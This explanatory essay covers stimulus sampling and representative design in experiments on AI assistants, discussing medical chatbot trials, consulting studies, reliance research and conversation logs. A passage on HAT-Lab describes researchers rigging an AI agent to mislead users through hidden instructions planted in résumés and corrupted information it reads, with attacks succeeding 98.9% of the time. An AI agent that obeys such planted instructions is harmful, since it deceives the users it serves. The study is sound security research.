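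In *Stimulus Sampling and Social Psychological Experimentation* (1999), Gary Wells and Paul Windschitl raise a problem that affects even experimenters who care only about causes. They imagine a researcher who thinks that people with long first names seem more intelligent. Half the participants read an essay attributed to "Fred" and half read the same essay attributed to "Mirajoul." If Mirajoul gets higher ratings, the number of syllables may not be the reason, because the names also differ in the ethnicity they suggest and in much else. Wells and Windschitl say that the functional sample size is one, since a thousand more participants would only establish more firmly that people rate Mirajoul above Fred.

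The flaw is obvious in the example of Fred and Mirajoul, but psychologists regularly used one man and one woman to study the effects of gender, or one child and one adult to study the effects of age. Because of this, studies of whether jurors believe child witnesses contradicted one another. Some found children less credible than adults, some more credible, and some equally credible, even though the child and the adult in each study followed the same script.

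In 1989 Wells and two colleagues had jurors judge the credibility of 14 eight-year-old, 14 twelve-year-old and 14 adult witnesses, with seven jurors judging each witness. Credibility varied much more within each age group than between them, and a randomly chosen eight-year-old had about an even chance of seeming more credible than a randomly chosen adult. Earlier studies that compared one child with one adult had tested only whether that particular child was more believable than that particular adult.

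Wells and Windschitl also tested whether psychologists notice the problem. They emailed faculty and students a fictional report in which passers-by gave directions to a man 88% of the time and to a woman 57% of the time. The study in the report included 1,020 passers-by but used only one man and one woman to ask for directions. Some versions of the report called them "the male accomplice" and "the female accomplice," while others named them as Frank Miller and Judy Tendore. The 48 faculty members, 72 graduate students and 106 undergraduates who took part were insensitive to the problem unless it was made rather obvious.

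The problem arises when the experimenter varies the example itself. If participants with and without an assistant all work on the same medical scenario, the scenario can't explain a difference between the groups, though the difference may not appear with other scenarios. A study has the same problem as the study of Fred and Mirajoul if it compares "high-stakes" with "low-stakes" questions using one of each, or "warm" with "cold" assistants using only one version of each personality.

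### How many scenarios, and how many people

Even when both groups get the same scenarios, the choice of scenarios adds error to the result. The psychologist Herbert Clark made this argument influential in 1973. In Wolsiefer's summary, researchers who ignore the variation among stimuli can generalize only to other participants who face exactly the same stimuli. Charles Judd, Jacob Westfall and David Kenny repeated the warning in *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology* (2012) because researchers still seldom accounted for the sampling of stimuli.

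Their remedy is to treat the stimuli as a random factor. The analyst regards the scenarios in a study as a sample from many that the researcher might have used, just as the participants are a sample of people, and counts both kinds of variation as error. For a simple study with two groups that work on the same scenarios, one group with an assistant and one without, the error in the average effect is roughly:

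squared standard error ≈ t²/m + 4s²/N

Here m is the number of scenarios, N is the total number of responses (one per participant), and s is the standard deviation of individual responses. Each group supplies N/2 responses, so each group's average has a squared error of s²/(N/2), and the two add up to 4s²/N. The spread of the assistant's true effect across scenarios is t, which is large if, for example, the assistant helps a lot with rashes but does harm with chest pain.

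Suppose the outcome is whether a person makes the right decision, so s is about 50 percentage points, and suppose t is 10 points. The table shows what happens to a study with 1,200 people and ten scenarios when the researcher recruits ten times as many people or writes ten times as many scenarios.

| People | Scenarios | Standard error of the average effect | Standard error of one scenario's effect |
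|---|---|---|---|
| 1,200 | 10 | 4.3 points | 9.1 points |
| 12,000 | 10 | 3.3 points | 2.9 points |
| 1,200 | 100 | 3.1 points | 28.9 points |

Writing 90 more scenarios improves the estimate of the average slightly more than recruiting 10,800 more people, and is probably far cheaper. With ten scenarios, no number of people can bring the standard error below 3.2 points, which is the square root of t²/m. If the true average effect were 6 points, a study with ten scenarios would miss it more than half the time, however many people took part. *Replicating Studies in Which Samples of Participants Respond to Samples of Stimuli*, by the same three psychologists, makes the general point that even with unlimited participants, a study's chance of detecting a real effect typically stays below 100%.

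An analyst who leaves out the t²/m term gets a standard error of 2.9 points with 1,200 people and 0.9 with 12,000. Suppose the assistant makes no difference on average across all the scenarios that might have been used, because it helps people in some and harms them in others. The analyst should then report a statistically significant effect 5% of the time. With the numbers above, the analyst would report one 19% of the time with 1,200 people and 59% of the time with 12,000. According to *Choosing the correlation structure of mixed effect models for experiments with stimuli* (2019), this false alarm rate can rise to 100% as participants are added. The reported effect is real for the ten scenarios tested, but the analyst is wrong to present it as an effect of the assistant in general.

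How much it helps to add scenarios depends on t, which nobody knows before running a study with several scenarios. If t were only 2 points, the original study would have a standard error of 3.0, almost all of it from differences among people, and more scenarios would hardly help. Simulations suggest that a study may need more than 100 stimuli when effects are small, according to *Implementing planned missingness in stimulus sampling designs*. Nobody can work carefully through 100 medical scenarios in one sitting, but researchers can give each participant a subset, chosen in advance so that the participants together cover the whole set.

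### Scenarios that nobody drew at random

The formula assumes that the scenarios are a random sample from some population, but researchers nearly always make them up or pick them by hand, so treating them as a random factor may seem unjustified. *Choosing the correlation structure of mixed effect models for experiments with stimuli* argues that a random factor doesn't require a fully random draw, because the researcher could have used other words, pictures or situations. It adds that participants in psychology experiments are seldom a random sample either.

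This is a good reason to report the larger standard error. But a standard error measures only how much the result would vary if the researcher picked again in the same way. If the researcher tends to pick tricky questions, picking 1,000 of them gives a very precise estimate for tricky questions. The general-knowledge questions in the 1991 study of overconfidence were of this kind, and adding more of them would not have brought the result closer to the one for randomly drawn cities.

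One researcher's choice of test situations can skew a whole field if others reuse them. Psychologists studying "risky shift" found that people made riskier choices after discussing a problem in a group. Almost all of the studies used the same set of problems, which later turned out to be highly unrepresentative. Each successful replication with those problems made the finding look stronger. Judd, Westfall and Kenny therefore recommend that researchers who repeat a study use a new, comparable and often larger sample of stimuli, as well as new participants.

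A large number of scenarios can also mislead if the scenarios are too similar. In *LinkedOut*, Simonsohn (2025) examines a study he otherwise admires, which tested for racial discrimination on LinkedIn. Economists created about 400 profiles of fictitious young men and sent more than 30,000 connection requests. They generated the photographs with AI and used an editing program to turn each one into a matching photograph of a man of the other race. People accepted requests from the profiles with photographs of White men about 3 percentage points more often.

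The economists used 197 pairs of photographs, but the faces may have been less varied than that number suggests. When Simonsohn compared the results pair by pair, they varied no more than they would have by chance if every pair had exactly the same effect. This surprised him, because among 197 men some should look friendlier or more trustworthy than others. He then looked at the eight photographs from the pairs with the most extreme results and could not be confident that they showed more than one White man and one Black man. The economists replied that they had faced constraints in generating more varied faces and that uniform ones had some advantages in their study.

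In the formula, t was close to zero for these photographs, but it might not be for the faces of real LinkedIn users, and the study's 197 pairs might have been equivalent to only a few. The same could easily happen with written scenarios. *Recalibrating the Compass* (2025) lists generating experimental materials in large quantities among the ways language models are changing social science. A researcher can now generate 1,000 medical scenarios in an afternoon, but if the model keeps writing the same articulate, worried patient with one clear symptom, the correct value of m in the formula may be nearer to ten.

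### A few scenarios, each examined closely

Uri Simonsohn, Andres Montealegre and Ioannis Evangelidis think the debate over how many stimuli to use has focused on the wrong goal. In *Stimulus Plots* (2025), Simonsohn explains that psychologists have long chosen stimuli in the hope that the effect would carry over to stimuli they didn't choose. The three researchers would instead choose stimuli to make sure the effect occurs for the reason the experimenter has in mind. On this view, five to ten stimuli can be more than enough in many experiments, provided the researcher chooses them carefully and looks at the result for each one.

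His main example is a 2022 study of when people think it is acceptable to reveal someone else's secret wrongdoing. The researchers wrote 20 pairs of vignettes, each with an intentional and an unintentional version. In one pair, Ross either brings illegal drugs to a party and takes them, or plans not to take any but gives in when a friend offers. On average across the 20 pairs, participants found it more acceptable to reveal intentional acts than unintentional ones (3.20 against 2.55). The difference was highly significant, and the published article reported only this averaged result.

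When Simonsohn and his colleagues plotted the pairs separately, 11 of the 20 were statistically significant on their own. The largest effect came from a story about John, who cuts himself either deliberately, to deal with emotional pain, or by accident while chopping vegetables. Participants may have wanted to reveal John's secret to get him help, not to punish a deliberate wrong. In the story at the other extreme, Kathy surprises her husband with opera tickets that she has either kept secret for months or forgotten to put on the calendar. The effect there ran slightly the other way, perhaps because buying someone opera tickets isn't wrong.

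The nine pairs without significant results may still have had an effect, because each pair had only part of the data. Even scenarios with identical effects will give uneven results by chance, just as five people who each flip a fair coin 20 times probably won't all get ten heads. Simonsohn therefore plots how much the results would vary by chance if all 20 pairs had the same true effect, and compares the actual results with that range.

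An average can also conceal effects that cancel out. In a 2023 study, 105 undergraduates chose partners for a task from photographs of people in expansive or constricted poses. On average, they chose Black partners 23% of the time in one pose and 22% in the other, and the researchers concluded that poses did not influence people's willingness to interact with Black partners. But one man was chosen 47% of the time in the constricted pose and 13% in the expansive one, and the effect of pose was significant for about half of the Black partners individually. Simonsohn argues that poses did influence the choices, in different directions for different partners.

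It is easy to explain a surprising result after seeing it, and Simonsohn describes his own explanation of John and Kathy as speculation. A researcher who drops John from the study because the story seems confounded, but keeps other stories that happen to favor the theory, could do more harm than one who reports a plain average. Testing the explanation requires a new experiment, such as one with several secrets that call for help and several that call for punishment.

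It is better to prevent such problems before collecting data. In *Stimulus Sampling Reimagined* (2025), the three researchers describe the usual selection of stimuli as unsystematic, undocumented and impossible to reproduce. They propose Mix-and-Match, a form of stratified sampling, which means dividing the possible stimuli into kinds and taking some from each. Other researchers can repeat the procedure, and those who use it report how they carried it out on a disclosure form. For a study of medical advice, a researcher might list the kinds of complaint people have, decide how many scenarios to take from each kind, and publish both the list and the rule. Scenarios as different as John's cuts and Kathy's opera tickets would then be less likely to be averaged together by accident.

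The table of standard errors shows why this advice conflicts with the advice to use many scenarios. With 1,200 people and 100 scenarios, each scenario gets 12 responses, and the estimate of its effect has a standard error of almost 29 points, which is too large to tell apart scenarios with different effects. With the same number of people and ten scenarios, the standard error is 9 points, still too large to detect most differences, and reducing it to 3 takes 12,000 people. A researcher with a fixed budget therefore has to choose between learning the average effect fairly well and learning something about each scenario.

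### Whether harm can occur, why it occurs and how often

Suppose someone with chest pain asks an assistant for advice, the assistant says to wait until morning, and the person waits. To find out whether this can happen, researchers should look where it is most likely, as Björkman's rule allows, even if the situation is rare. One well-documented case is enough to show that it can, and Mook's defense fully applies. Failing to find a case is harder to interpret. If 300 scenarios chosen by hand produce no harm, the researcher has learned that those 300 are safe under the test conditions. If the 300 were a random sample of real conversations, with one person's response to each, the researcher could also say with 95% confidence that the rate of harm in the population of conversations sampled, under those conditions, is below about 1%.

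Systematic experiments are best suited to finding out why people wait. Researchers need to compare answers that differ in one respect, such as whether the assistant sounds certain. Using only one certain answer and one uncertain answer would repeat the mistake of Fred and Mirajoul, so researchers should write several pairs that differ from each other in other ways and check that the effect appears in each. If it appears only in some, they have reason to vary the conditions more widely, as Almaatouq and colleagues propose, to find out what the effect depends on. The scenarios don't have to occur in their natural proportions, because nobody will read the average as an estimate of how often people wait.

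How often people come to harm by waiting is the one question that can't be answered well without Brunswik's rule. Researchers must define the population of situations, then either sample from it or reproduce its statistics, as Hammond did with the highways. They must also use many different scenarios and treat them as a random factor. They can still over-sample dangerous cases if they know how common those cases are. Integrative design could also help once somebody has measured how often each combination occurs.

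One study can address two of these questions if the researchers plan for it. They might draw 100 conversations at random to estimate the rate of harm in ordinary use, add ten deliberately chosen dangerous ones, and report the two sets separately. If they pooled all 110, the result would depend on how many dangerous conversations they had chosen to add, so it would not measure the rate of harm in either ordinary use or dangerous situations.

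## Experiments that use scenarios written by researchers

Researchers who test how AI assistants affect people usually write the scenarios themselves. This lets them give every participant the same problem, decide in advance which answers are right, and avoid leaving a sick person to depend on a chatbot. But the scenarios reflect the researchers' judgment about which situations matter, and readers seldom learn how often similar situations occur.

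### Ten medical scenarios and 1,298 people

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) ran a large and careful experiment of this kind, reported in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. They tested whether large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots, help ordinary people work out what medical problem they might have and what to do about it.

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, starting from summaries of common conditions published by Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence. In one, a 20-year-old student suddenly gets a very severe headache while at the cinema with friends. Each scenario also gave more detail about the patient's lifestyle and medical history than the case required, so that participants had to pick out what mattered. The doctors revised each scenario until they agreed that one of five courses of action was clearly best: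 self-care, a routine appointment with a general practitioner, urgent primary care, the emergency department or an ambulance. Four other doctors, who didn't know the intended answers, then listed the conditions each patient might have. Participants got credit if they named any condition on the combined list for that scenario.

The participants were UK adults recruited through Prolific, an online platform for finding research subjects. Each worked through one or two scenarios. The researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to join a control group. People in the control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, and they mostly used a search engine or the National Health Service website. Each of the four groups produced 600 responses.

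When the researchers gave the full scenarios directly to the models, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of people using the models, which puts the control group's success rate at no more than about 48%. The groups did not differ significantly in how often they chose the right action. Overall, 43% of responses were right, compared with the 20% expected from guessing, and all four groups tended to underestimate how serious the condition was.

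The chatbots therefore made people worse at naming what might be wrong and no better at deciding what to do. The second result probably matters more to patients, because someone who goes to the emergency department with the wrong diagnosis in mind will still see a doctor.

### Where the information got lost

The models did worse in conversation than when given the scenario directly. GPT-4o mentioned a relevant condition in 66% of conversations, Llama 3 in 67% and Command R+ in 73%. An even larger loss came afterwards, when participants left the right suggestion out of their answers.

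Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the person's first message left out information the model needed, and the person mentioned more symptoms later in only seven of those 16. One participant with the gallstones scenario didn't say where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. Two others, with a brain hemorrhage scenario, told GPT-4o in very similar words about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, but only one said that the headache had come on suddenly. GPT-4o told that person to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

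The models mentioned an average of 2.21 possible conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. Participants listed an average of 1.33, of which 39% were correct, so they did only slightly better than someone picking from the models' suggestions at random. One participant explained a choice by saying that the AI "seemed pretty confident," which is a cue of the kind Brunswik's lens model describes. The scoring may account for part of the loss, because a list needed only one match to succeed, which favored the models' longer lists.

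The 94.9% and 34.5% figures come from two different situations. The models working alone had a doctor's written account of the case, which hardly anyone at home could supply. Comparing chatbot users with the control group is a fairer test of whether a chatbot helps, because both groups started from the same text and had to decide for themselves what to type.

### Exam questions and simulated patients

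AI companies and researchers often test medical knowledge with MedQA, a set of questions from medical licensing exams. Bean and colleagues tested the models on 236 MedQA questions about the conditions in their scenarios. The models' exam scores were higher than their users' scores in 56 of 60 comparisons, and in some cases the exam score was above 80% while the user score was below 20%. The exam scores were also largely uncorrelated with the user scores, so researchers couldn't use them to predict which model or scenario would cause trouble.

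The researchers then replaced the participants with GPT-4o, which played the patient in 300 conversations with the three models. These simulated patients chose the right action 57.3% of the time and named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people did. They were also too uniform, since in 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right action or none did.

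A simulation might still show which scenarios people find hard, even if its scores are too high. For the choice of action, the relationship was weak. Where simulated patients scored ten points higher on a scenario, real people scored only about two or three points higher. For naming conditions, there was no visible relationship. But each estimate comes from only ten scenarios, so the margins of error are wide. For people naming conditions with Command R+, the estimated slope was −0.01, give or take 0.51, which is compatible with no relationship or a fairly useful one. The experiment shows clearly that simulated patients did better than real ones, but determining whether they find the same scenarios hard would take more scenarios or evidence from other studies of simulated users.

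### What the ten scenarios represent

Bean and colleagues stratified their sample of people to match the demographics of the UK population, but they had no comparable procedure for the scenarios. The doctors chose common conditions whose symptoms they could describe without technical terms: brain hemorrhage, a blood clot in the lung, tinnitus, ulcerative colitis, kidney stones, gallstones, pneumonia, anemia, the common cold and hay fever. They didn't draw the cases from records of what patients complain about or what people ask chatbots.

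A brain hemorrhage therefore counts about as much as a cold in the averages. If, hypothetically, people chose the right action for 70% of colds and 20% of brain hemorrhages, a test with one scenario of each would give an average of 45%. Colds are far more common, so the success rate among everyone with either condition would be close to 70%, although most of the serious harm would come from the hemorrhages. The 43% in the experiment is the same kind of average, and it would have been different if the doctors had written three scenarios about colds.

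The doctors also started from diagnoses, whereas people who consult a chatbot start from symptoms. All ten patients had a diagnosable condition, so the scenarios leave out people worried about a harmless twinge, whom a chatbot might frighten or reassure. They also leave out cases on which doctors would disagree, because the three doctors kept revising until they agreed. The researchers needed clear cases to score the answers, but real complaints are often less clear. This selection probably raised the scores of the models working alone more than those of the participants, who lacked the medical training that would have made the right answer obvious.

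None of the participants in the experiment were ill, so they had only the text to consult when a chatbot asked a follow-up question, whereas a real patient could press on the sore spot or look at the rash. But the participants also had a written list of symptoms, while a real patient may not realize that a stiff neck is related to a headache. Bean and colleagues acknowledge that their participants didn't feel the urgency and stress of a dangerous symptom. Fear might make people describe their symptoms either more carefully or less carefully, so it is hard to guess which way this skews the results.

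People in the three chatbot groups had to send at least one message per scenario, so, as the researchers point out, the results show the effect of instructing people to use a chatbot. At home, people choose when to use one. Someone might ask a chatbot about hay fever but call an ambulance for a crushing headache. If people mostly turn to chatbots when they're useful, a study that requires their use underestimates how much they help. If people turn to them mainly when they can't get an appointment, the right comparison may be with doing nothing, which wasn't one of the conditions.

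The study's margins of error don't account for any of this. They are calculated from the number of responses and ignore the variation among scenarios, so by the formula for scenarios as a random factor, they are too narrow for a claim about medical questions in general. The experiment does establish that an assistant can have the right answer and still fail to communicate it to the person asking, and the conversations show two ways this happens.

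### Repeating the experiment with newer models

Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, so the three models are now more than two years old and the 34.5% is not a reliable estimate for current assistants. They describe their results as a lower bound on performance because newer models are likely to score higher on medical benchmarks, but they consider it unclear whether users will benefit from those gains. A better model could make up for an incomplete first message by asking better follow-up questions, but it is less clear that it would get people to act on the right suggestion once they have it.

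The researchers published the ten scenarios, the data and the code, so others can repeat the experiment. However, the doctors wrote new scenarios partly to make sure that the models hadn't been trained on them, and newer models may have been, now that the scenarios are online. The control group would also be different, because search engines made only limited use of AI summaries in 2024, and a participant who searches for symptoms today may well read an AI-written answer without opening a chatbot. A repeat of the experiment might therefore find a smaller difference between the groups even if chatbots were no better or worse.

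For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who had run experiments, nearly all randomized controlled trials (RCTs), on how AI affects human performance. Interviewees described both difficulties. One said that people six months later will be more familiar with chatbots and so will perform differently. Another pointed out that researchers can't rerun a human trial on a new model as they would a benchmark, because they have to recruit a new group of people each time.

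A good replication would therefore test an old model alongside the new ones. Llama 3 is suitable because anyone can download it. Using both the ten original scenarios and a new set would show whether an improvement extends beyond the original ten.

### When the choice of task reverses the result

The ten medical scenarios at least all involved the same kind of question. An experiment with management consultants shows how much results can depend on the choice of task. In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, Dell'Acqua and colleagues worked with the Boston Consulting Group to test 758 of its consultants, about 7% of those in comparable jobs at the firm. The consultants worked without AI, with GPT-4 as it was in mid-2023, or with GPT-4 and a short introduction to writing prompts.

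About half of the consultants did 18 tasks, ranging from creative to analytical, to develop ideas for a new product. The researchers had chosen these tasks to suit GPT-4. Consultants with AI completed 12.2% more tasks, finished them 25.1% faster and produced better work. The average quality score was 4.38 without AI, 5.68 with GPT-4 and 5.86 with GPT-4 and the introduction.

The other half worked on a business problem that combined figures with interviews from the company and its customers. The researchers chose it because GPT-4 could not do it well. Without AI, 84% of consultants got it right, compared with 71% of those with GPT-4 and 60% of those with GPT-4 and the introduction to prompting. Coherence was a poor guide to correctness on this problem, since graders gave the AI-assisted answers average coherence scores of 6.90 and 7.33, compared with 5.86 for answers written without AI.

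Dell'Acqua and colleagues call the boundary between the two kinds of task a "jagged frontier," because tasks that seem equally hard to a person can fall on opposite sides of it. On its own, the first half of the experiment would suggest that AI makes consultants faster and better, and the second half that it makes them worse. Both results are sound for the tasks used, but neither shows whether AI helps consultants overall, because nobody counted how much of a consultant's work falls on each side of the frontier.

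The evidence for harm is also narrower than the evidence for benefit. It comes from a single business problem, so by Wells and Windschitl's reasoning the functional sample size is one. GPT-4 could have failed because of features that have little to do with the problem being a complex managerial task. AI abilities have also changed since 2023, and a problem chosen because GPT-4 would get it wrong may well be easy for a current model. The finding most likely to last is that the consultants, working in their own field, couldn't reliably tell when a task was beyond the AI's abilities.

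### How often the advice is wrong

Many researchers measure reliance, which means acting on an assistant's advice whether it is right or wrong. The ideal, which researchers call appropriate reliance, is to follow good advice and reject bad advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measured it.

The experiments had an average of about 309 participants. In 20 of the 22, the participants were novices, mostly members of the public or online crowd workers. In nearly half, the tasks were unrelated to the participants' expertise. In 20 of the experiments, people first made a decision on their own, then saw the AI's advice and could change their minds. This design shows who changed an answer because of the advice, but outside an experiment people often ask an assistant before they have an answer.

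Seven of the 22 experiments used simulated AI systems instead of real ones. One reason to do this is that a real chatbot can give two people different answers to the same question. *Evaluating Generative AI in the Lab* (Park, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a trade-off between fidelity and control, and mentions that some researchers show everyone answers generated in advance. Preparing the answers also lets researchers decide how many will be wrong, which can determine the result.

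Suppose people follow an assistant's advice 90% of the time, whether it is right or wrong. They will follow wrong advice in 45% of their decisions if half the advice is wrong, but in only 4.5% if one piece in 20 is wrong. The first figure is ten times the second and would make a more alarming headline, even though people behave the same way in both cases. An even split is convenient for researchers because it gives them plenty of both right and wrong advice to analyze.

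Researchers can avoid this problem by reporting how often people follow advice when it is wrong, which is 90% in both cases. That works only if the number of errors people see doesn't change how they behave, and it probably does. In *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), an experiment on AI agents, 193 participants said beforehand that they had heard of or experienced problems with AI. They rated their trust in it at 3.65 out of 5, compared with 4.30 for the other 110, and also said they checked its work more often. This is only a correlation, and distrustful people may notice more problems. But someone who has just caught an assistant making five mistakes probably trusts its sixth answer less than its first.

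The next table adds two cases in which people adjust. The figures are invented.

| Advice that is wrong | Advice people follow | Decisions that follow wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 90% | 45% |
| 1 in 20 | 90% | 4.5% |
| 1 in 2 | 60% | 30% |
| 1 in 20 | 95% | 4.75% |

If people adjust as in the last two rows, a test with many errors overstates both how often people's decisions follow wrong advice and how much of the wrong advice they reject. People would follow wrong advice in 30% of their decisions in the test, compared with under 5% in ordinary use. They would reject 40% of the wrong advice in the test, compared with 5% in ordinary use. A company that relied on the 40% figure would greatly overestimate how well its users catch rare mistakes.

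Testing at a realistic error rate takes more decisions, but the number is manageable. If 309 people each receive 20 pieces of advice, and one of the 20 is wrong, researchers can still observe 309 responses to wrong advice. They would first need to check a sample of real answers to estimate the real error rate. People's trust may also take longer than one session to settle, and Raees and Papangelis found that researchers have rarely studied how reliance changes over time.

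### Ratings of realism

Some researchers ask participants whether the test felt realistic. Li and colleagues did so when they tested whether people notice that someone has tampered with an AI agent, an assistant that can carry out tasks such as sending email. They built a platform called HAT-Lab with nine scenarios, such as choosing among job applicants or booking travel, and each of 303 participants worked through three. In every scenario, they set up the agent to mislead the user. With the weakest of three types of warning, only 8.6% of participants noticed a risk.

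All participants rated the tasks at least "moderately realistic," and 78.6% gave one of the two higher ratings. Li and colleagues present this as evidence of ecological validity, in the newer sense of resembling the real world. They argue that the low detection rate therefore reflects how people behave with real agents.

The ratings help rule out the explanation that people missed the tampering because the tasks seemed absurd or the software confused them. But participants can judge only what they have seen. Someone who often sorts résumés with an AI agent can tell whether the task resembles that work, but can't know what fraction of résumés contain hidden instructions to the agent. Every task in HAT-Lab included an attack, and in the researchers' own checks the attacks succeeded 98.9% of the time with GPT-4o, the model they used. If only one task in 10,000 included an attack in ordinary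 use, rarely checking for them might be a sensible way to save time.

The 8.6% figure still shows that people can easily miss an attack when one occurs. They might miss a larger share at home, where attacks are presumably rarer, or a smaller share when the email account is their own. But neither the figure nor any rating of realism can show how often agents mislead people in practice.

The researchers aimed five of the nine scenarios at one type of attack, in which someone corrupts the information an agent reads, because it was the most common type in the research literature. The mix of scenarios therefore reflects what security researchers write about, which may differ from what happens to users. The consulting experiment has a similar limitation. Eleven senior partners and directors confirmed that the tasks tested skills that mattered in the job, but they didn't estimate how often consultants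 face problems that GPT-4 gets wrong.

### How researchers choose scenarios

The medical and consulting researchers asked experts to write the scenarios, which is a reasonable way to avoid mistakes that would make a case implausible. But experts see only a selection of cases. Doctors, for example, know less about people who asked a chatbot and stayed at home than about people who came to see them. The people who stayed at home matter most in a study of whether chatbots keep people away from doctors.

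Researchers can use a checklist to choose more varied scenarios. *Towards Interactive Evaluations for Interaction Harms in Human-AI Systems* (Ibrahim, Huang and colleagues, 2025) suggests planning scenarios around why people use an assistant and how they work with it. It divides harmful uses into three kinds: a person sets out to hurt someone, is hurt by their own use of the assistant, or hurts someone else without meaning to. Its example of the third kind is an employer who trusts a biased assessment and makes a discriminatory hiring decision.

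They also describe five ways of working with an assistant:

- **Collaborative:** the person and the assistant write and revise a report together.
- **Directive:** the person hands over a whole task, such as creating a marketing campaign.
- **Assistive:** the person writes a document and the assistant suggests edits.
- **Cooperative:** each does a separate part, such as the assistant making charts while the person writes the analysis.
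- **Explorative:** the person chats or brainstorms with no particular task in mind.

Combining the three kinds of harm with the five ways of working gives 15 types of scenario. The ten medical scenarios are all of one type, in which a person who might be harmed gets help with a decision but remains in charge of it. That is reasonable for a study about medical advice, but it shows how little of the range one experiment covers. Researchers can use the scheme to find missing types, but not to estimate how common each type is, so a study with one scenario of each type would still be what Brunswik called canvassing. It would also miss harms that take weeks to develop, unless the researchers followed people for that long. Ibrahim and colleagues are particularly concerned about such harms, for example when someone comes to depend on an empathetic chatbot and puts off getting professional help.

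The 16 practitioners interviewed by Paskov and colleagues described obstacles to choosing tasks well. Many of them worked on biological risks or cybersecurity, where the question is whether AI would help an attacker. One, who was having stand-in attackers try to break into a simulated computer network, worried the network might not be realistic enough for the result to matter. Another said researchers have to restrict which routes an attacker can take, because otherwise they couldn't study anything. AI that doesn't help with the route they chose may still help with the others.

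Money and time also limit the choice of participants. The studies that the practitioners discussed ranged from fewer than 20 participants to nearly 5,000, with a median of 110, and mostly recruited whoever was easy to reach. One researcher who wanted to know how lawyers use AI tested law students because lawyers' time was too expensive. The double standard that Brunswik complained of is therefore weaker in some of these studies, which sample people almost as casually as they sample situations.

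Some of the practitioners proposed shared libraries of test tasks, so that each team wouldn't have to write its own. They suggested asking experts and decision-makers beforehand how well each task represents the real problem, and recording what different results would imply. Shared libraries would make studies easier to compare, but they could also repeat the mistake of the risky-shift studies, nearly all of which used one unrepresentative set of problems. That risk would be lower if a library were large, its users drew tasks at random, and someone regularly compared the tasks with what people actually do.

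*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, a set of 33 guidelines published in 2026, approaches the problem from the reporting side. The *Principles and Guidelines* list short, artificial tasks among the threats to external validity and advise researchers to specify the people, tasks, settings and AI systems to which their findings apply. They include a template sentence for stating a result. Filled in for the medical experiment, it would run roughly as follows:

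In 2024, UK adults recruited online played the patient in one or two of ten scripted scenarios during a single session. Being told to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+ lowered their odds of naming a relevant condition by about 43% (95% interval: 31% to 53%), compared with using whatever they would normally use at home. Generalizing beyond this setting requires more evidence.

That is much harder to misread than a claim that chatbots give bad medical advice. The guidelines are new, and nobody has yet tested whether following them improves research. The template also has a gap that matters for representative design, because a researcher can describe the task as "ten medical scenarios" without explaining where they came from. Researchers could add a sentence saying what population of situations they had in mind, how they picked these ten from it, and what they left out.

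## Drawing situations from records of real use

To sample situations at random, researchers need a list to draw them from, called a sampling frame. A poll might use the electoral register. Studies of AI assistants usually use a record of what people typed and what the assistant replied. Every such record leaves out some people and some kinds of use, just as the electoral register leaves out people who never registered, and sampling at random from the record can't correct for these omissions.

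### Conversations that anyone can download

The best-known public collection is WildChat. Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) gave people free access to ChatGPT in exchange for permission to collect their conversations, then published 1 million of them, each with the time, the user's country and state, and a scrambled version of the user's IP address. Outside researchers can read the full conversations, so WildChat is the easiest place to find real situations for a test.

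WildChat is a less reliable guide to how people in general use assistants. Its users had agreed to share what they wrote, so someone with an embarrassing rash may have gone elsewhere. Others may have come because the service was free and anonymous. Zhao and colleagues found a richer variety of potentially toxic uses in WildChat than in other public collections. Some topics are also unusually common. *WildVis* (2024), which presents a tool for exploring such collections, reports a distinct cluster of WildChat conversations about writing prompts for the image generator Midjourney, and a cluster about chemistry in a similar collection, LMSYS-Chat-1M.

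WildChat has since grown, but the later data are harder to use. For *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), researchers cleaned a larger release and kept about 2.5 million conversations from 1.8 million scrambled IP addresses. They were cautious about results for individual users because a family can share one address and a phone's address can change during the day. They also found huge spikes in daily conversations late in the period that didn't look like people chatting, so they used only conversations from before September 2024 to avoid most of this activity.

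Researchers often narrow the sampling frame further before they draw from it. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) started with 1,039,785 WildChat transcripts and kept the 478,498 in English. It then removed immediate refusals and anything tagged as adversarial, explicit or unclassifiable, and drew 100,000 of the rest at random. These exclusions were sensible for a study of how ordinary conversations go wrong, but they might also remove a frightened question about a sexual symptom because it was tagged as explicit, or a vague message from someone in distress because it was unclassifiable.

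### Logs that only the company can open

The companies that run assistants have much more complete records. In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) report that by July 2025, 700 million people were sending ChatGPT 18 billion messages a week. The researchers drew about 1.1 million conversations at random and took one message from each.

Even this frame has gaps that matter for research on harm. The researchers excluded users who gave their age as under 18, users who had opted out of having their messages used for training, logged-out users, closed or banned accounts, and all business and education plans. They also excluded deleted conversations, including any that users regretted.

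Chatterji and colleagues did not read any of the messages. An AI tool removed identifying details, and a language model then sorted each message into categories, using up to ten earlier messages as context. To check the sorting, the researchers compared the model's choices with people's choices on conversations from WildChat, which they could read. If people write differently when they don't expect their messages to be published, the model may be more or less accurate on ChatGPT messages than on WildChat conversations.

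Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, analyzes private conversations with a system called Clio. As *CLIOPATRA* (2026) explains, a language model writes a short description of each conversation without identifying details, and Clio groups similar descriptions into clusters. It then discards small clusters, such as those with fewer than 50 conversations, and another model grades the remaining summaries for privacy. Discarding small clusters protects people with unusual problems, but it also keeps their situations out of the summaries. The summaries may still expose private information. *CLIOPATRA* is about extracting it, and *Clio* (2024) acknowledged that identifying details could get through if several safeguards failed together.

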